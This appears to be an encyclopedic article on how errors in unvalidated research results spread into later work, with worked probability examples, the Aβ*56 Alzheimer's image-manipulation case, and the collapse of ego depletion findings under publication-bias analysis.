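# Propagation of errors from unvalidated results into later research

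## How one result comes to rest on another

Errors propagate in research when a flaw in one result makes later results that rely on it unsound. A scientist designing an experiment assumes that the instruments work and that earlier measurements were right. A mathematician proving a theorem usually cites other theorems without proving them again. Most of this reliance is reasonable, since nobody could redo a whole field before adding to it, but it means that a result can be unsound even if the people who produced it made no mistake.

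A large literature examines how many published findings are wrong in themselves. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) observed in *Is This Correct?* that this literature mostly leaves out research that is wrong because it builds on wrong research. They said this is because such dependencies are hard to understand and control.

### What a citation does and does not show

Citations are the visible sign that one paper relies on another, but most reflect little influence. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked researchers how much particular references in their 2015 papers had influenced their research choices. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references on a scale from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without this reference) to 5 (the reference motivated the entire project). They gave 54% of the references a 1 or a 2. The estimated probability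 of a 4 or 5 was higher for highly cited references, at 15.6% for a reference with 1,000 citations compared with 6.2% for a reference with one. On that estimate, a paper with 1,000 citations has shaped the core of roughly 150 later papers.

An earlier result can influence a paper without supporting it. If the paper cites the result only as background or as a view to dispute, the result's failure affects only the sentence that cites it. A paper that uses an earlier result, for instance by taking over its method or data, is a *dependent* of that result, but how much the result's failure damages it varies widely. A staining technique may still work even if the main finding of the paper it came from is false. A meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one estimate, may barely change when one study in twenty is removed. In an *essential dependence*, the later result loses its support if the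 earlier one fails. The clearest example is a theorem whose only proof uses a false lemma.

The survey's scale measures influence, which does not correspond to these distinctions. A reference can motivate an entire project whose own data are new and sound, so the findings could stand even if the reference were wrong. But a whole paper can depend on a one-line citation for an antibody or a statistical correction, even if that citation influenced nobody's thinking. Citation counts, even weighted for influence, are therefore a poor guide to how much later work would be undermined if a given result were wrong, and judging that requires reading the papers that rely on it.

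### Primary and secondary errors

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A *primary error* is a mistake or fabrication in the result itself. A *secondary error* is a result that is unsound only because something it depends on is unsound. Secondary errors are hard to spot because the paper may contain valid reasoning and genuine data. An unsound conclusion may still be true, and someone may later establish it by another route, but the original reason for believing it is gone.

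A *dependency graph* makes the structure visible. Each point is a result, and an arrow runs from each result to those that build on it. The arrows never form a loop, since a result can build only on what came before. Here is an invented example with six results:

```
A ────> B ────> D ────> F
        │
        └─────> E <──── C
```

A is a laboratory test for a protein. B is the finding, made with that test, that patients with a certain disease have too much of the protein. D is a calculation, based on the levels in B, of the drug dose that would bring patients back to normal, and F is a treatment guideline that adopts that dose. C is a genetic study that implicates the same protein without using the test. E is the conclusion that the protein plays a part in the disease. Either B or C alone would be enough to support it.

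Suppose the test in A reacts to the wrong protein. A then contains a primary error, and B, D and F contain secondary errors. E is still supported, because C is unaffected. The guideline in F may never mention the test, so a reader who looked up only the papers that cite A would find only B. If the mistake had been in D instead, only F would have contained a secondary error.

### Chains and redundancy

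Two calculations illustrate why the shape of the graph matters. The numbers are for illustration and describe no particular field. Take a result that needs ten earlier results, each 95% likely to be right, and suppose that their errors are independent of one another. The chance that all ten hold is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A result can have about a 40% chance of lacking full support even if each earlier result it relies on is at least 95% certain, not counting any mistakes in the new work itself.

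Now take a result with two independent lines of support, either of which would suffice, and let each line need five results of the same quality. One line holds with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 and fails with probability 0.23. The chance that at least one line holds is

1 − (1 − 0.95⁵)² ≈ 0.95.

Both cases involve ten earlier results with the same error rate, but redundancy raises the probability that the conclusion is correct from 60% to 95%. A single chain of ten would reach 95% only if each link were about 99.5% reliable, which would mean cutting the error rate to a tenth.

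This calculation depends on the two lines being independent. If they share one result, the chance that at least one holds drops to about 92%, and adding more lines that rely on that result cannot raise it above 95%. Thirty agreeing studies that all used the same test or dataset may therefore make a field look better supported than it is, because a flaw in that test or dataset would affect all thirty.

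### Why researchers rarely recheck

Cost is the most obvious reason researchers build on results without repeating them first. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent cancer papers. The team completed 50. None of the 193 was described fully enough for the team to design a repeat without asking the original authors, who gave no help or did not reply for 32% of the experiments. The process took 197 weeks on average, and the final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. At those rates, a laboratory whose next project relied on ten such experiments would spend over half a million dollars and nearly four years checking them, even if it ran all ten at once. Errington and colleagues point out that $53,000 may be modest compared with the money that follow-on research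 loses on findings that do not hold. That is true for the field as a whole, but one laboratory would pay for the check, and everyone else who relied on the same results would share the benefit.

Reanalysing existing data is cheaper than running a new experiment, when the data are available. In SCORE, a US-funded programme that assessed social and behavioural research, data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

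Many researchers rely on peer review, in which other specialists read a manuscript before publication, instead of checking results themselves, but it is a weak substitute. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ three papers, each containing nine deliberately planted major errors. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, and short training courses made little difference.

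In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on the language model GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published papers from two leading machine learning conferences and a journal. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and it found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. Human experts confirmed 83% of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined. Most mistakes were minor, and even a "substantive" one doesn't necessarily make a paper's conclusions false, because the term covers anything that could alter a result or seriously confuse a reader. Still, the results show that many mistakes get past review at venues that other researchers trust.

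AI reviewers already find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to eleven AI configurations between March and June 2026. The best configuration caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader should have asked for. The test did not count false alarms, and its errors differ from those in the BMJ trial, so the figures are not directly comparable. A more important limitation for secondary errors, which Litvak notes, is that these systems have no up-to-date record of current knowledge in a field to judge a new paper against. Human reviewers also mostly judge the manuscript in front of them, so a reviewer who caught every primary error in a paper could still pass it even if it rested on a false result published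 elsewhere.

Researchers may also get less credit for repeating a study than for doing a new one. *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,630 researchers. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 83% thought a *replication*, a repeat of a study with new data, was harder to fund than a new study, and 67% thought their institution would value new work more. About 43% had never tried to replicate anyone else's published research. Only 7% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* describes how Eliot Smith, an editor of a leading psychology journal, rejected failed replications of a precognition study without review, explaining that "This journal does not publish replication studies,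 whether successful or unsuccessful".

Researchers disagree about how rare rechecking is. Cobey and colleagues cite a count in which 0.13% of articles in leading education journals described replications. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging* suggests that counts based on database searches are far too low. Nearly 20% of the 1,224 psychology articles in that study named replication as an aim, repeated earlier methods or re-examined earlier findings, and database searches miss over 80% of such articles. Partial rechecks inside new work therefore seem fairly common, but they are of limited use to someone who is deciding whether to build on a result and cannot find them.

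According to *Replication After Collins*, a study of how psychologists carry out replications, sociologists of science have long found that researchers rarely copy another team's protocol, and do so only when they doubt the result. A wrong result that looks right will therefore get the least checking. An unchecked result may still be true, but *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes the basis for relying on it as incomplete. *Verification debt* is the stock of unchecked claims that later claims or decisions already rely on.

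### How errors come to light

Failed replication is the best-known route, but a single failure rarely settles the matter. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers as part of SCORE. The result was statistically significant and in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% when each paper counted once. The median effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 to 0.10. Success rates ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen criteria. A failed replication does not prove the original wrong, because it can miss a real effect or differ from the original in a way that nobody thought important. Even so, the 95% reliability in the ten-link illustration looks high for fields like these.

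Image forensics requires no new experiments. Analysts examine published images, such as the protein bands on a laboratory blot, for regions that someone has copied, spliced or reused. This kind of scrutiny discredited the Aβ*56 papers in Alzheimer's research. Readers often post such concerns on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Image forensics cannot detect cases where researchers honestly measured the wrong thing.

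Sometimes a problem with a result shows only when people try to use it. In two separate efforts, the drug companies Amgen and Bayer tried to replicate dozens of prominent laboratory findings, mainly about cancer, and reported success rates of 11% and 25%. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* notes that neither report identified the findings. The companies could drop their own projects, but other laboratories could not tell which results to avoid. Academic researchers can also keep failed replications to themselves. In the survey by Cobey and colleagues, 47% of respondents had at some point failed to replicate another team's study, but 85% had never heard from anyone who had failed to replicate theirs.

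In mathematics and theoretical computer science, the evidence for a result is in the paper itself, and readers check it by following the argument line by line. One mistake that Bianchi and colleagues report comes from a 2021 paper on neural networks that process graphs. The proof had to show that two different graphs never receive the same summary. It assumed that equal summaries must come from the same set of end points, which does not follow, since different end points can carry equal values. Language models can also find subtler faults. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a model that found flaws in an advanced cryptography proof when prompted to attack its own conclusions repeatedly. A *formal proof* allows stricter checking because it is written in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step.

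### Three quantities to compare

Three quantities make it possible to compare cases from such different fields. *Detection delay* is the time from a flawed result's appearance to its public exposure. It continues to grow while a failure is known only privately, as it did for the unnamed findings that failed at Bayer and Amgen. The date of exposure is clear when someone publishes a counterexample to a theorem, but much less clear when replications fail one by one over a decade.

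The *number of essential dependents* is how many later results lose their support if the flawed one fails. The *share of dependents that fail* is that number divided by the number of all results that used the flawed one. In the six-point graph, A has four dependents (B, D, E and F), of which three are essential, so 75% of them lose their support if A fails. The two measures can rank flawed results differently. A small flaw in a widely used dataset might undermine very few of its thousands of dependents, while an error in an obscure lemma might undermine the only two results that use it.

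The longer a flaw stays hidden, the more later results come to depend on it. They accumulate faster when people produce new results faster, as AI systems now allow. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) calculates that if a researcher can produce *k* times as many plausible manuscripts while the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking available per manuscript falls roughly as 1/*k*. If checking doesn't keep up well enough, secondary errors in automated research could multiply faster than anyone removes them.

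## The Aβ*56 papers in Alzheimer's research

In March 2006, *Nature* published evidence that a protein assembly called Aβ*56 caused memory loss in mice. Several laboratories soon looked for Aβ*56 and could not find it, but researchers kept citing the paper, and most learned of the signs of manipulation in its images only in July 2022. Very little Alzheimer's research depended on the paper, contrary to what some news reports then suggested, but it influenced more work than some leading researchers have acknowledged.

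### The amyloid hypothesis and oligomers

Amyloid-beta (Aβ) is a short fragment that enzymes cut from the amyloid precursor protein (APP). In Alzheimer's disease, it collects between nerve cells in deposits called plaques. In 1992, John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the *amyloid hypothesis*, that the build-up of Aβ starts the disease. The strongest support for this hypothesis comes from genetics. People who inherit certain mutations in the gene for APP, or in the genes for part of an enzyme that cuts it, develop Alzheimer's unusually early.

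The amount of plaque in a brain, however, is a poor guide to how impaired the person was. Many researchers came to suspect *oligomers*, small clusters of Aβ that stay dissolved instead of settling into plaques. A dimer contains two copies of Aβ and a dodecamer twelve. In 1998 the scientists who founded Acumen Pharmaceuticals proposed that oligomers could account for the brain damage. A co-author of the 2006 paper later wrote that oligomers "won by default" because genetic evidence implicated Aβ and plaques did not match the symptoms, so some unseen form of Aβ had to be responsible. The comment appears below *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, a report on Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers.

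### What the 2006 paper reported

By 2006 the evidence pointed to oligomers, but nobody knew which form caused the damage in a living brain, as Alzforum explained at the time. *A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* (2006) offered an answer. Its first author, Sylvain Lesné, was a postdoctoral researcher in Karen Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota.

The team used Tg2576 mice, which carry a human form of APP linked to Alzheimer's. Their memory is normal until about six months of age, then declines until 14 months. They lose no neurons during this decline, and abundant plaques form only after it. Something other than plaques or neuron loss therefore had to explain the early decline.

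The team searched brain extracts for a form of Aβ that appeared when the memory problems did. *Alzheimer's disease*, a 2009 review of how Aβ affects connections between neurons, describes the results. Single Aβ molecules and clusters of three and six were already present in younger mice with normal memory, which seemed to rule them out. Only the levels of clusters of nine and twelve tracked the memory decline. The team named the cluster of twelve, which weighed about 56 kilodaltons, Aβ∗56 ("A-beta star 56").

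A correlation could not show that the cluster caused the impairment, so the team purified it from the brains of impaired mice and injected it into young, healthy rats. The rats then performed worse on a task they had already learned. If the result was right, drug developers had a specific molecule to target.

### How a western blot can mislead

The main evidence for the cluster came from western blots, which separate the proteins in a sample by size. A researcher treats tissue extracts with detergent and loads them side by side at the top of a gel. An electric current pulls the proteins through the gel, and smaller ones travel farther. The researcher transfers the proteins to a thin membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest, which then shows up as a dark band. The band's position indicates the protein's size, and its darkness indicates roughly how much there is.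 Many blots also include a *loading control*, a band for another protein that should be equally abundant in every sample. If the controls match, a darker Aβ band means more Aβ and not just more brain extract.

Someone who alters the image can therefore alter the finding, by copying a band into a lane that had none, splicing in lanes from another experiment, or erasing a band at an inconvenient size. The 2006 paper's argument depended on which bands appeared at which age, so any of these changes could create or hide the pattern. According to Alzforum, bands in the paper that supposedly showed two different control proteins were exact duplicates. Without a real control, a reader cannot compare the lanes properly, even if the Aβ bands are genuine.

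Ashe argued on PubPeer that similar-looking bands are not always copies, because bands close to each other on a gel can have similar shapes. *The amyloid Western blot* (2022), a sceptical blog post, objected that the *Science* article publicising the allegations had not answered her argument, and that the method of aligning the bands was unvalidated. The objection was reasonable in 2022. Original records could have settled the question, but when the disputed paper's authors retracted it two years later, they said that the records could not verify the data.

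A genuine blot can also mislead. In a 2012 review, Iryna Benilova, Eric Karran and Bart De Strooper warned that the detergent in the 2006 protocol might itself make Aβ clump together. Antibodies can bind to the wrong protein. Ashe's laboratory had reported the 56-kilodalton species in human spinal fluid, but in a 2019 paper it suggested that those bands might have come from fragments of APP. A researcher who failed to find the species could easily attribute the original result to an unintentional artefact.

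### Failed searches that few people heard about

Doubts appeared as early as 2006, when a researcher at Lund University posted a long comment on Alzforum listing several concerns, though none about the gels. In 2008 Dennis Selkoe, a leading Alzheimer's researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and colleagues published two papers reporting that they could not find Aβ*56 in human brain tissue or spinal fluid. These papers did not directly contradict the original finding, which came from mice. Dominic Walsh, who worked with Selkoe, also cites a 2009 paper describing a search for Aβ*56 in mice.

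Other failures stayed private until 2022, when researchers described them in comments to Alzforum. A group at the Uniformed Services University in Maryland had tried to reproduce the blots for about a year before moving on. Colin Masters at the University of Melbourne had looked for the bands and never seen them. A researcher at McGill University said "generations of students" had not seen them either. Walsh had also searched human brains without publishing the result. Ashe had shared detailed protocols with Walsh's team and joined calls to work out what the team was doing wrong, but the team eventually gave up.

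These groups had understandable reasons not to publish. Ashe describes the cluster as "metastable", meaning it can easily fall apart or change form, so a laboratory that failed to find it might only have mishandled the sample. Ruling that out would have taken more months of work on something the laboratory no longer believed in. Walsh had long ago dismissed the cluster as an artefact, but had not doubted Lesné's and Ashe's honesty.

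Outside these groups, some researchers still took the cluster seriously. Two researchers in Düsseldorf, who had never been able to show the cluster clearly, said that journal reviewers had repeatedly asked them to demonstrate it in their samples. The 2020 review article *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers* still described the cluster's toxicity to neurons as generally accepted. If three or four more laboratories had published failures around 2010, both the reviewers' requests and that description would have been much harder to defend.

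### How the image problems came to light

The investigation that exposed the images began when a lawyer hired Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist at Vanderbilt University, to examine research behind an experimental Alzheimer's drug from Cassava Sciences. The lawyer's clients were two neuroscientists who had bet that the company's share price would fall, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Detours in the labyrinth of Alzheimer's disease*. While reading PubPeer for that work, Schrag noticed complaints about Lesné's figures. He then flagged figures in 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of which concerned Aβ∗56, but found nothing suspicious in papers from Ashe's laboratory that Lesné had not co-authored.

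Schrag alerted the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the journals in January 2022. The journalist Charles Piller spent six months investigating for *Science*, which showed the images to two independent image analysts and several Alzheimer's researchers. All agreed that the problems were real. Piller also learned that Lesné's former supervisor in France, Denis Vivien, had withdrawn a joint manuscript because of doubts about some of its images. *Science* published Piller's article, *Blots on a field?*, on 21 July 2022.

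The detection delay to that date was 16 years and four months. Selkoe would put it at about two years, because he thinks the failed searches had settled the matter by 2008. They had settled it for specialists who followed the subject closely, but most others had no public warning that anything was wrong with the data. The delay also had little to do with technology, because the duplicated bands had been in print since 2006 and Schrag says the examination of Lesné's images was done by eye, without specialised software.

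### Retractions from 2024 to 2026

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2022. Ashe first asked for a correction, arguing that the faulty images did not affect the conclusions, and requested a retraction when the editors refused. The *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) cites "excessive manipulation, including splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool". Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one did not reply to the editors. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that the paper had more than 2,500 citations and that, according to Retraction Watch, no paper with so many had been retracted before.

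The university's review found no research misconduct related to the *Nature* paper. Lesné nevertheless resigned effective March 2025, and the university did not explain why. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer's researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025) reported that by then the university had told journals about data concerns in four more of Lesné's papers and recommended retraction "where appropriate".

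Later in 2025 the journal *Science Signaling* retracted a 2017 paper linking the cluster to changes in tau, the other protein that builds up in Alzheimer's. Lesné objected to that retraction too, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's reposted news roundup, *Alzheimer's Paper Retracted; Lipoic Acid and MS; Botched Autism Drug Rollout*. In July 2026 *Neurobiology of Aging* retracted a 2011 paper comparing the effects of different Aβ oligomers. *Retraction notice to "Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers"* (Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2026) raises concerns that a figure in the paper duplicated one from the *Nature* paper. Ashe and Walsh were both co-authors of the 2011 paper.

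The journals retracted these two papers because of concerns about the papers' own data and images, that is, for suspected primary errors. Neither journal gave reliance on the 2006 result as a reason, so the retractions don't show that its failure spread to later work.

### Ashe's case that the cluster is real

Ashe called it "devastating" that a co-worker might have misled colleagues, but maintains that the cluster exists. In 2022 Ashe told Alzforum that laboratory staff regularly detected it in some mice of two strains. In 2024 the laboratory published *Aβ∗56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice* (Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues), which reported finding the cluster in several strains of mice before dense plaques appeared. It also reported that the memory of young, healthy mice worsened after they received the purified cluster. Ashe cited recent research supporting the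 original findings as one reason for agreeing to the retraction.

The team then studied human brains and reported the results in a conference abstract, *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß∗56 is associated with Alzheimer's dementia independently of amyloid pathology* (Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe, 2025). They compared donated tissue from people with normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's dementia, with 19 to 23 people in each group. They matched the groups for age and chose samples with similar amounts of plaque. Aβ*56 levels were higher in the people with dementia, and higher levels were associated with worse scores on several cognitive tests.

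These results give some reason to think the retracted paper's conclusion may be partly right. But they come from the same laboratory and rely on the kind of blot that other groups have struggled to reproduce. The human study also cannot show whether the cluster causes dementia or accompanies it. An independent laboratory still needs to purify the cluster and repeat the memory experiment.

### The dispute over the paper's influence

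Selkoe and Cummings argued in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*, a letter to *Science*, that Piller's article greatly exaggerated the paper's importance. They wrote that researchers had found by 2008 that they could not replicate its findings, and that its effect on the amyloid hypothesis was "minimal, if any". About 16% of Alzheimer's drugs then in development were based on that hypothesis. Only a few of those drugs targeted oligomers directly, and none specifically targeted Aβ∗56. Walsh agreed that losing the finding mattered little to the field, which had plenty of other evidence on oligomers. Mathias Jucker at the University of Tübingen thought research would have developed the same way without it.

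Several of the people making this case had financial ties to companies developing drugs against Aβ. Selkoe was a director of Prothena Biosciences, Jeffrey Cummings had consulted for more than two dozen companies, and Walsh worked for Biogen. But anyone can check the claims about what each drug targets, and Schrag did not dispute them.

In a later reply to several prominent researchers, which Retraction Watch posted, Schrag disputed the claim that the paper had hardly mattered, noting that Google Scholar recorded 256 citations of it in 2020 and 2021 alone. That is about 128 a year, close to the paper's average of roughly 140 a year between publication and retraction (though that average may come from a different database). There is little sign in the citation rate that the field dropped the finding in 2008.

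Schrag also responded to researchers by quoting their own earlier papers. Hardy had denied ever citing the 2006 paper, but a 2006 review by Hardy cited it. So did a 2021 review whose authors included Hardy, Masters and Cummings, who in 2022 signed the letter calling the paper's impact minimal. De Strooper had cited it many times, including in a 2011 review about drug development. Schrag considered the paper "an important part of the rationale for targeting oligomers".

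The quotations show that leading researchers took the finding seriously for years, but that little of their argument rested on it. Hardy's 2006 review cited the Aβ*56 paper together with studies from 1998 and 2002 for the claim that small Aβ clusters affect behaviour and electrical signalling in the brain. The 2011 drug review listed it as one of three references. In 2008, De Strooper's group said that they had "confirmed" earlier behavioural effects, citing it among seven papers and reporting their own data from mice. In each case the claim would still have support without the Aβ*56 paper, like conclusion E in the six-point graph.

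Other reviews support Schrag's view more strongly. Another 2006 review, by Hardy and Harry Orr, cited only the Lesné paper for its statement that oligomers strongly depress the activity of synapses, the connections between neurons. The 2009 review, *Alzheimer's disease*, used the rat injections to argue that a soluble form of Aβ taken from a brain can directly disrupt brain function, although it doubted that the larger clusters were the only harmful ones. Both reviews could have cited other experiments, but their authors evidently found this one unusually persuasive. Jucker may be right that the field would have reached the same point anyway, but the Lesné paper probably made many people more confident in the field's direction.

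### What depended on it

The papers whose conclusions require Aβ*56 to exist are mostly studies of the cluster itself. The experiment in the 2017 paper was meant to show how the cluster changes signalling in neurons, so it is meaningless if the cluster does not exist. The same is true of reports that its level rises with age or that it might serve as a marker of disease. Most of these papers came from Ashe's and Lesné's laboratories, and Alzforum found few if any from elsewhere.

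Other papers used the finding but have results that hold without it. *Characterization of a Novel Mouse Model of Alzheimer's Disease*, published in 2015, measured both dimers and Aβ∗56 in a new strain of mice because earlier work had linked both to memory problems. The dimers increased late in life, but Aβ∗56 never appeared. If Aβ∗56 turns out to be an artefact, its absence from these mice means little, but the measurements of dimers and plaques still describe the strain.

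Neither side has counted the papers that would lose their support without the finding. There are probably dozens at most, since so few laboratories worked on the cluster, and that would be a small percentage of the 2,500 citing papers. But they could be a large share of the much smaller number that used the finding in an experiment.

The case that Aβ*56 shaped funding is weaker. Piller noted that annual NIH support for work labelled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" had risen from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021. The label covers every kind of oligomer, and Acumen's founders count more than 5,000 articles on Aβ oligomers since 1998. Some of the money presumably went to projects on Aβ*56, and excitement about it may have helped other projects get funding, but neither Schrag's reply nor the letter to *Science* identifies a grant that depended on it.

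The evidence is much clearer for drugs. Lecanemab, an antibody that US regulators approved in 2023, came from a laboratory at Uppsala University that had published work in 2001 on an inherited mutation that makes Aβ form large soluble clumps. Acumen developed its antibody, ACU193, using a synthetic mixture of oligomers that its founders had described in 1998, and says that Aβ∗56 played no part. Both lines of work began before the *Nature* paper, so it cannot have been their starting point. Other antibodies targeted plaques or single Aβ molecules. Ashe told Alzforum in 2022 that no clinical trial had targeted the class of oligomers to which Aβ∗56 belongs. ACU193, then in its first trial, binds oligomers of many sizes but was not designed to attack Aβ∗56.

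Researchers also lost time to the finding in ways that a dependency graph would not show. Neither the year of failed blots at the Uniformed Services University nor Walsh's unpublished searches led to a paper that relied on the finding.

### Why the amyloid hypothesis did not fall with it

Popular accounts often missed these distinctions. When the allegations appeared, BioSpace's *Scientific Community Questions Anti-Amyloid Theory* said that, if true, they could set the field back by nearly two decades. In 2026, Boing Boing's *A major evidence review found Alzheimer's drugs probably don't work* still linked the drugs' poor results to fraud and described fabricated papers as "propping up the dominant treatment approach".

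The amyloid hypothesis was 14 years old when the *Nature* paper appeared, and the genetic evidence for it does not involve Aβ∗56. Many other laboratories have also found evidence that some oligomers harm the brain, although some researchers consider that evidence weak for reasons unrelated to Aβ∗56.

The amyloid hypothesis faces serious objections. Several antibodies have cleared much of the plaque from patients' brains with little or no benefit to their thinking, and critics reasonably take this as evidence that plaques are not the main cause of dementia. That argument does not depend on whether the images in the 2006 paper are genuine. Ashe had been warning for over 20 years that drugs against plaques would probably fail, and she regarded Aβ∗56 as a different target.

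Schrag does not blame misconduct for the lack of a cure either. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, he attributes it to the complexity of the disease, and is more concerned about the money and people that laboratories waste trying to replicate fraudulent research.

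## Ego depletion and social priming

A finding can mislead a field for years even if nobody fabricated it. This happened in social psychology with *ego depletion* and *social priming*. Ego depletion is the idea that using self-control temporarily leaves a person with less of it. Social priming is the idea that incidental cues, such as words associated with old age, change people's behaviour without their noticing. Hundreds of published experiments seemed to support each idea, but the effects shrank to almost nothing when groups of laboratories ran larger and stricter tests. Fraud played a small part. The Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel invented data for some priming studies, but most researchers in both fields ran real experiments and analysed them in ways their colleagues considered normal.

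### The radish experiment and its successors

*Ego depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998) described the experiment that made the idea famous. Students who had skipped a meal sat in a room that smelled of fresh cookies. The experimenters told some of them to eat only radishes, while others could eat cookies and chocolates and a third group saw no food. Everyone then worked on an unsolvable puzzle. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with 19 minutes for those who ate sweets and 21 for those who saw no food. Baumeister and colleagues argued that resisting the cookies had used up a limited inner resource, which the students then lacked for the puzzle.

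Psychologists often express such differences as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. They usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) puts the radish result at 2.05, from 67 participants. That is about as large as the height difference between men and women, which is surprising for an effect of resisting cookies for a few minutes.

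Other researchers copied the design because it was cheap and easy to adapt. One group does a task that demands self-control while a control group does an easier version, and then both do an unrelated second task that also demands self-control. If the first group does worse on the second task, the experimenter counts the difference as depletion. Dang (2017) wrote in *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect* that over 300 independent studies had found the effect.

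Many of these studies tried to refine the theory. Some reported that depletion was stronger in people who believed that willpower is limited, and others proposed that it works by reducing motivation. These refinements have nothing to explain if the first task does not impair performance on the second. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, list social, clinical, health, cognitive and consumer psychology among the areas that the theory influenced.

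### A laboratory that blamed itself

Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis had trouble reproducing the ego depletion effect in their own laboratory. Hagger (2021) recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that, because many other laboratories had succeeded, they decided to pool the published experiments to find out which conditions produced the effect. Their 2010 meta-analysis covered 198 tests and gave an average d of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.67). If that figure were right, the average person in a control group would do better than about 73% of a depleted group. The team continued to assume that they were doing something wrong in their own laboratory.

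Hagger's team had left unpublished studies out of its meta-analysis because it regarded publication as a form of quality control, a view Hagger now considers naive. To check whether missing failures could explain the result, the team calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel it out. It concluded that so many were highly unlikely to exist.

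Evan Carter and Michael McCullough had also failed to produce the ego depletion effect. They turned to the meta-analysis for advice on designing a better experiment, and realised while reading it that its estimate of the effect's size might be badly inflated. The laboratories that could not find Aβ*56 had faced a similar problem, because a failure looked like a sign of poor technique as long as everyone else seemed to be succeeding.

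### How positive papers accumulate without an effect

Suppose that an effect does not exist. Under the usual standard, 5% of experiments will find a statistically significant difference anyway, and half of those differences will be in the predicted direction. Flexible analysis raises that rate. A researcher might measure several outcomes and report the one that worked, exclude unusual participants after seeing the results, or keep adding participants until the difference becomes significant. If a researcher has five independent chances of this kind, the probability of at least one false confirmation rises from 2.5% to

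1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.12.

These practices were common. Carter and McCullough cite a survey of psychologists that put their prevalence at 62% for excluding data afterwards, 72% for stopping data collection when the result was significant, and 78% for not reporting every outcome. Most of these researchers probably thought they were cleaning up noisy data.

If an effect does not exist and each small experiment has a 10% chance of falsely confirming it, 100 experiments will produce about ten successes and 90 failures. If journals publish only the successes, readers see about ten positive papers and no negative ones. They would see about as many positive papers if the effect were real, each experiment had a 50% chance of detecting it, and researchers had run only 20 experiments.

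A reader who knows that journals leave out failures should learn very little from those ten papers, because ten successes would have appeared whether or not the effect is real. The useful evidence is the number of failures, which was ten if the effect is real and 90 if it is not, but nobody published that number. A reader who mistakes the ten papers for the whole record will find them overwhelming. Each success is five times as likely if the effect is real (50% compared with 10%), so ten of them would multiply the odds in its favour by 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million.

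Small samples also exaggerate the effect's size. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, a defence of ego depletion that Baumeister co-wrote, reports that the 2010 meta-analysis covered 10,782 participants, or about 54 per test. With 27 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.55. The meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.62, but if journals printed only significant results from experiments this small, the published average would be above 0.55 even if the true effect were zero.

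The hundreds of experiments from different laboratories were less independent than they appeared because they shared *publication bias*, the tendency of journals and authors to publish positive results and leave out negative ones. Each new positive paper sustained the bias by giving the next laboratory more reason to distrust its own failure to find the effect.

### Estimating what was missing

Carter and McCullough looked for signs of this bias in the 198 results, 151 of which were statistically significant. Even if the true effect were as large as the published studies suggested, experiments with these sample sizes would have detected it only about 55% to 63% of the time, giving about 109 to 125 significant results. The probability of getting 151 or more was below 1 in 17,000.

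They also tried to correct for unpublished studies. Without publication bias, small and large experiments should find roughly the same average effect, though results from small ones vary more. If failed experiments go unpublished, the small experiments that remain will tend to show larger effects, because they need a larger difference to reach significance. PET fits a line to the relationship between precision and effect size, then extends it to estimate the effect in a hypothetical experiment with perfect precision. For ego depletion, the estimate was −0.10, with a confidence interval from −0.23 to 0.02, so the corrected effect was indistinguishable from zero.

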